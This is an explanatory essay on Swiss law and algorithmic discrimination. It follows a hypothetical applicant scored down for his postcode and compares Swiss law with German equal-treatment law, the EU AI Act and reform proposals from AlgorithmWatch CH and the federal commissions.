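Driton, a hypothetical Swiss citizen whose parents came from Kosovo, applies for a job at a private firm, a loan from a bank and a housing benefit from his canton. All three use scoring software that deducts 20 points for his postcode, and he misses each threshold by five points. Among applicants with equally good files, the software accepts 40% overall but only 10% of those with Kosovar roots, though Driton doesn't know any of these figures.

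For the **job**, Driton can invoke Article 328 of the Code of Obligations if the court applies it to applicants, and otherwise Article 28 of the Civil Code. A Portuguese applicant could also invoke the equal treatment at work that the agreement on free movement guarantees to EU citizens. Driton can't use the Gender Equality Act or its easier standard of proof, so he must show that he lost the points because of his origin. If no human assessed his application, he can ask the firm for the logic of the decision and may learn that the postcode counted, but he has no such right if a recruiter looked at his score before rejecting him. His right of access also doesn't extend to other people's data, so he can't use it to find out about the 40 and the 10. He would have to find other rejected applicants, or persuade an organisation to send the firm pairs of artificial CVs that differ only in the postcode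 and in signs of origin.

Driton's case is weakest for the **loan**, because employment law doesn't apply. He can still rely on Article 28, but with the same problems of proof. The rules on the abuse of rights and on racial discrimination in the Criminal Code require deliberate conduct, so they don't cover a bank that bought the software without knowing about the deduction. The bank could also argue that borrowers from this postcode default more often. Article 28 allows overriding interests as a justification, though courts are reluctant to accept purely commercial ones. The rules on fully automated decisions are more likely to apply to a loan, which helps Driton, because lenders often decide online within seconds. However, a lender can avoid these rules by getting his express consent to an automated decision.

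He can invoke the constitutional ban itself against the **canton**. The authority must also give reasons for its ruling, which he can appeal. If neither the caseworker nor the appeal body can explain how the score came about, he can challenge the ruling for its lack of reasons without first proving discrimination, an advantage he lacks in the other two cases. If the authority does give the postcode as its reason, his case is harder. A court that regards the postcode as a stand-in for origin can treat the deduction as direct discrimination, but a court that regards it as a neutral criterion has to apply the unsettled law on indirect discrimination. The federal Data Protection Act does not apply to cantonal authorities, so his rights to information depend on his canton's data protection law.

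### How Germany and the EU differ

Germany has had a general equal treatment act since August 2006. According to the German government's reform bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026), the act implements four EU directives and covers both employment and civil law. In Germany, Driton could use it against both the employer and the bank. Under section 22, he would need to prove only facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side would then have to show that it had not discriminated. Finding those facts would still be difficult when he cannot see how the software treated anyone else.

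The reform is meant to make the act more effective. Among other changes, it would give people four months instead of two to assert a claim, according to a Bundestag paper. The German parliament first debated the bill in June 2026, and its legal affairs committee held a hearing on 5 October. Von Stosch (2026), in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz* ("The long road to effective protection against discrimination"), finds that the draft only partly achieves its aims.

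On 11 November, Lorch and Streitbörger objected more specifically in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (2026) ("A new law for yesterday") that the draft ignores algorithmic discrimination. One of their examples is a Black courier whose delivery company locked him out of his work account because its face recognition had failed to identify him. According to a Bundestag paper, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, also considers that the present act deals with the problem inadequately. A separate motion in the Bundestag asks lawmakers to "clarify" that the ban applies to automated decisions and to AI, which suggests that its supporters believe the act already covers such decisions. The German dispute is thus mostly about how to make an existing ban work for algorithms, a ban that Switzerland still lacks.

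The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties before anyone has suffered harm. Its high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, which are Driton's three cases. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, whereas the Swiss impact assessment normally happens once. They must also examine training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act lets them process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Act does not bind Switzerland, but Swiss companies that sell such systems in the EU must comply.

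The EU has postponed all of these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A rejected applicant in Munich can sue the employer under the equal treatment act, but until the duties apply, the AI Act does not oblige the software's maker to look for the bias that caused the rejection.

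## What does AlgorithmWatch CH want changed, and how have others responded?

AlgorithmWatch CH wants Switzerland to have a ban on discrimination that binds companies, as Germany has, and duties to look for bias before anyone sues, as the EU plans. Its 2023 position paper ends with eight demands on the scope of the law, prevention, enforcement and research. In November 2025, the two federal commissions that had ordered the legal opinion, on women's issues (EKF) and against racism (EKR), published their own proposals in *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung – Empfehlungen* (2025) ("Recommendations"). They agree with AlgorithmWatch CH that a general ban should cover companies, but ask for less on several other points.

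| Issue | AlgorithmWatch CH | The two commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ban for private parties | General ban, perhaps through a general equal treatment act | General equal treatment act |
| Burden of proof | Mainly on the accused party | Eased for the claimant |
| Checks on systems in use | Regular independent audits, for companies and authorities | Random checks, at least in public administration |
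| Transparency | Public registers for authorities, disclosure duties for companies | Public register for the federal administration |
| Group actions | For civil-society organisations | For organisations that specialise in discrimination |

### A ban for companies, and how far it should reach

AlgorithmWatch CH justifies the ban by noting that private parties use algorithmic systems to rent out flats, price insurance, check credit and fill jobs. It mentions a general equal treatment act only as one possible form for the ban. The commissions call such an act indispensable. They say it would cover direct and indirect discrimination by the state and by private parties, and that lawmakers could model it on the Gender Equality Act and the Disability Discrimination Act. Driton, the fictional Swiss citizen who lost 20 points for his postcode, could then invoke the same rule against the employer,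 the bank and the canton.

The legal opinion is more cautious. According to the summary by EKF and EKR, it lists a general act as one of several possible measures, though ideally such an act would contain the rules Switzerland needs. Braun Binder and colleagues want technology-neutral rules because Swiss law also protects people poorly against discrimination by humans. This is a good argument against a special statute on algorithms, but not against AlgorithmWatch CH's main demand, a general ban, which would also bind a landlord who chooses tenants by hand. Müller and Pannatier themselves asked lawmakers in 2024 to focus on a system's effects.

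A neutral act may leave it unclear how the ban applies to software, and the summary acknowledges that legal scholars would still have to work this out. In Germany, twenty years after the general act came into force, Lorch and Streitbörger complain that its reform leaves out algorithms.

AlgorithmWatch CH also wants a longer list of protected characteristics, to cover proxies and traits that lawmakers have not yet thought of. This could make the ban on discrimination too vague. If postcode were a protected characteristic, an insurer that charges more for household insurance in a district with many burglaries would have to justify every premium there. Many other variables are linked to a protected characteristic, as years of work experience are to age, so companies could hardly tell in advance which data they may use.

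The opinion avoids much of this problem by treating a postcode as origin only where it stands in for origin. The list can then stay as it is, and a court examines whether the variable stands in for origin in the particular system. The insurer could produce its burglary figures, while Driton's bank would have to explain why its software accepts so few applicants with Kosovar roots. Some uncertainty remains, but employers already face similar uncertainty under the ban on indirect sex discrimination.

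The demand is harder to defend when software sorts people by a pattern that matches no recognised group. Suppose a lender's system gives a lower score to everyone who applies after midnight. That may be unfair, but a law against it would amount to a general ban on arbitrary decisions by companies, which would restrict freedom of contract far more than a ban on discrimination does. AlgorithmWatch CH itself describes the constitutional ban as protection for stigmatised groups, and people who apply late at night are not a stigmatised group. If most of them were shift workers from immigrant families, the time of day might be a proxy for origin, and the opinion's approach would cover the case without a new characteristic.

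Both AlgorithmWatch CH and the commissions want the law to cover intersectional discrimination. A court would then compare women with foreign parents directly with other applicants, instead of checking sex and origin separately. This is difficult when few applicants share each combination of characteristics. Six characteristics with two values each produce 64 combinations, so an employer with 200 applicants would have an average of about three people in each. A vendor that pools results from many customers could test far more combinations, which is a reason to put duties on vendors as well as on the employers who buy from them.

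AlgorithmWatch CH says the ban should also apply when a discriminatory result follows from the system's logic and nobody intended it. Driton's bank could then no longer defend itself by saying it didn't know about the deduction for his postcode.

### Audits, registers and the cost to business

AlgorithmWatch CH wants companies and authorities that develop, offer or use algorithmic systems to carry out regular impact assessments and standardised, independent audits. These should cover risks in the data, the model, the purpose and the context of use. At the invented logistics firm, assessors could have asked before the purchase why a team leader needs five unbroken years of full-time work. Auditors would have compared the four women on the shortlist with the 48 men after the first round, and after the third they could have discovered that the recruiter had stopped opening files without a green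 mark.

Müller also told Heimann in June 2026 that AI companies should have to meet certain conditions before their products come on the market, and that those who use AI should have to meet conditions too.

The white paper from the universities of Zurich and Basel argues, against the worry about software, that biased software is easier to correct than biased people. But somebody has to find the bias first, so the argument supports audits. Even then, correction can fail, as it did with Amazon's recruiting tool.

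The commissions suggest mandatory tests before a product's launch as one possible measure for developers. They also want the law to clarify how such tests fit with data protection, because testers often need personal data to find out whether a system disadvantages a group.

The commissions propose some stricter rules for public administration than AlgorithmWatch CH does. Authorities should in principle use only systems whose logic the caseworker, the person affected and the appeal body can all follow. In sensitive areas, humans should make the decisions and software should only support them. Understandable logic would make decisions easier to challenge, but it would not rule out discrimination, since a simple table of points can be easy to follow and still treat women worse. Human decision-makers offer little protection if they copy the software's recommendation, as participants did in the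 University of Washington experiment. The commissions therefore want mandatory training for staff and a duty to check the output critically. It is uncertain how well this would work in an office where the software is supposed to save time.

AlgorithmWatch CH wants the results of assessments and audits of public systems to appear in public registers. It also wants private users to disclose their systems and results, particularly in sensitive areas. The commissions' register would cover only the federal administration and focus on systems that put fundamental rights at greater risk or affect people's rights and duties. It would therefore contain neither the bank's software nor the software used by Driton's canton. Leaving out cantons and municipalities is a considerable gap, because they run most of the police, the schools and social assistance.

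The main objection from business is that new rules are mostly unnecessary. In February 2025, economiesuisse, the umbrella organisation of Swiss business, argued that many Swiss laws are already "KI-ready" (ready for AI) and need only selective improvements. It wants lawmakers to respond to concrete gaps in particular sectors rather than restrict the technology to prevent problems in advance, and, in its phrase, to regulate the process and not the tool.

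Taken literally, this principle supports a general ban on discrimination, which applies to a decision whatever tool produced it. The claim that the laws are ready is also hard to reconcile with the legal opinion, which found that private law gives people inadequate protection whether or not software is involved. The gap is concrete enough, but it spans many sectors.

economiesuisse's reluctance to prevent problems in advance is a stronger argument against the demand for audits. AlgorithmWatch CH sets no minimum size or level of risk for them, and even a simple table of points can be an algorithmic system. Read strictly, a bakery that ranks five applicants in a spreadsheet would need an independent audit. An exemption for small firms with low-risk systems would remove much of the burden, and an audit of the vendor could spare its customers some of the work. The extra cost would also be smaller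 for exporters. BFH, the Bern University of Applied Sciences, advises Swiss organisations to take the EU's AI Act into account even if Switzerland chooses its own approach, because the Act also applies to what they sell in the EU.

### Proof, information and group actions

AlgorithmWatch CH wants the burden of proof to fall mainly on the accused party. A company would have to show that it did not discriminate and that it did everything it could to prevent discrimination, for example through audits. The commissions prefer the rule in the Gender Equality Act, under which the claimant must first make discrimination plausible.

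Under AlgorithmWatch CH's rule, any of the 148 people the logistics firm rejected in its third round might force it to justify itself merely by alleging sex discrimination. That includes the 52 men, even though the software favoured men as a group. Under the commissions' rule, a woman would first need some evidence, and the figures of 4 and 48 would probably be enough. The commissions' rule protects employers from baseless claims, but it only helps a woman who can get such figures.

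For this reason, the proposals on information matter as much as those on proof. The commissions and the legal opinion want people to be informed of decisions that are essentially partly automated, and to have a right to an explanation of them. The commissions argue that the risk of discrimination does not depend on the degree of automation. The logistics firm would have to tell applicants about the score even if the recruiter made the final decision, and on request explain the logic behind the score and which personal data it used. Lawmakers would have to define "essentially" so that employers would not have to disclose every use of a spreadsheet. The applicant would learn only about her own case, so she would still need an audit or a group action to reveal the difference between women and men.

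The commissions' most practical proposal may be to add a principle to the Data Protection Act that nobody may be discriminated against through the processing of their personal data. They consider this relatively easy to legislate because a supervisory authority already exists. That authority, the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner, can investigate on his own initiative or after a report, and has stated that the Act applies directly to AI systems that process personal data. Under Article 30 of the Act, a private party that breaches one of its principles infringes the affected person's personality. By adding the principle, parliament would therefore settle, for data processing, the question the Federal Supreme Court has left open under Article 28 of the Civil Code.

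The principle would hardly cover a landlord who turns a family away at the door without writing anything down, nor would it cover cantonal authorities. Article 31 also allows companies to justify an infringement by an overriding interest, which can include a credit check under certain conditions. Driton's bank would surely try this defence. The commissions propose the principle to supplement a general act, not replace it.

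Group actions would help people who cannot prove, or do not know, that software disadvantaged them. AlgorithmWatch CH wants protection to apply even if nobody can clearly identify the victims, and wants civil-society organisations to be able to sue companies and authorities. An organisation could then ask a court to stop the deduction for everyone from Driton's postcode. The commissions would also make proceedings free for victims, unless the claim is abusive.

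Article 89 of the Civil Procedure Code would already allow part of this if courts accepted that discrimination infringes personality rights. The commissions urge the courts to accept this, and the opinion recommends it too. But the courts are independent and can develop their case law only when somebody brings a suitable case. The first organisation to sue would risk the Federal Supreme Court rejecting the argument.

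### Research and the people affected

Lastly, AlgorithmWatch CH demands more research, more expertise within the authorities and a say for the people affected, including when lawmakers draft new rules. The FINDHR interviews suggest what these people could contribute. An auditor who compares results by surname would put the applicants who had changed their names in the wrong group and might underestimate the disadvantage, and only the applicants could tell the auditor why.

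The commissions want the federal government and bodies such as the Swiss National Science Foundation to fund this research, and researchers to have access to the relevant data. Access may matter more than money. Comparis could collect its insurance quotes because anyone can request one online, but nobody outside a company can look up how many women its software rejected.

Müller told Heimann that public research should go beyond observation and lead to publicly funded AI products, since large technology companies need not be the only suppliers. Public developers would also have to use data from the past, so their systems could discriminate too, but the state could require them to allow outside testing as a condition of funding.

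### What the government has decided so far

On 22 November 2023, two months after the position paper, the Federal Council ordered a review of the options for regulating AI. During the review, in 2024, AlgorithmWatch CH and its co-signatories appealed to the government to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) presented the results of the review in its *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Overview of the regulation of artificial intelligence"), which drew on a comparison of 20 countries, a legal analysis and a survey of planned rules in different sectors. In the survey, BAKOM found that AI raises similar problems across the sectors, particularly opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination, although their importance varies.

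In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the AI Convention, change the law sector by sector where possible and limit general rules to areas that affect fundamental rights. economiesuisse welcomed this cautious approach. Sector rules make sense for matters such as medical device safety but are less suitable for discrimination, because BAKOM found the problem across sectors and lawmaking field by field produced the present patchwork. The decision still allows a general ban, since discrimination clearly affects fundamental rights.

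Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025. Under Article 3, it applies mainly to public authorities and private parties acting on their behalf. Governments must also address the risks from other companies, but can choose how. Article 10 requires them to ensure that AI complies with the rules on equality and discrimination in existing international and domestic law. Because Swiss law has no general ban on discrimination by private parties, the government could argue that it can ratify the convention without creating one. The convention therefore gives Müller a weaker argument against companies than against authorities, which the constitution already bars from discriminating.

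It could still improve supervision, because Article 26 requires independent oversight. The commissions want the supervisory bodies to have enough staff and money, and a permanent advisory board from research and civil society. Money may be a problem, since Swiss IT Magazine reported in September 2026 that the federal administration had two million francs for developing the measures in its AI strategy and was dropping two of those measures.

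Müller argued her case on a panel at a conference about algorithmic discrimination in November 2025. In March 2026 the Council of Europe followed its convention with a recommendation on equality and AI that does not bind member states. Swiss legislation progressed slowly. The headline of Heimann's interview in June quotes Müller as calling the delay the "result of intensive lobbying" (translated).

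The government had planned to present a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026. On 28 October it took note of an interim report instead, and the consultation is now due in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) ("Federal government presents interim state of AI regulation"). The Federal Office of Justice is responsible for the binding rules. The areas the government intends to regulate across sectors include non-discrimination, data protection and transparency. The rules could therefore include what AlgorithmWatch CH wants, but until a draft appears, nobody can tell whether they will bind private employers, banks and insurers or mainly the authorities.

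The government did publish a guide to help companies and associations draw up voluntary AI codes, and a report on measures in individual sectors, for which officials surveyed all federal offices. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) ("How the federal government wants to regulate the use of AI") adds that a stocktake is meant to show where authorities use AI and where there are risks. The stocktake could become a basis for the federal register that the commissions want. The voluntary codes may encourage some companies to test their software for bias, but they would not give a rejected applicant a right to sue a company that has not adopted one.
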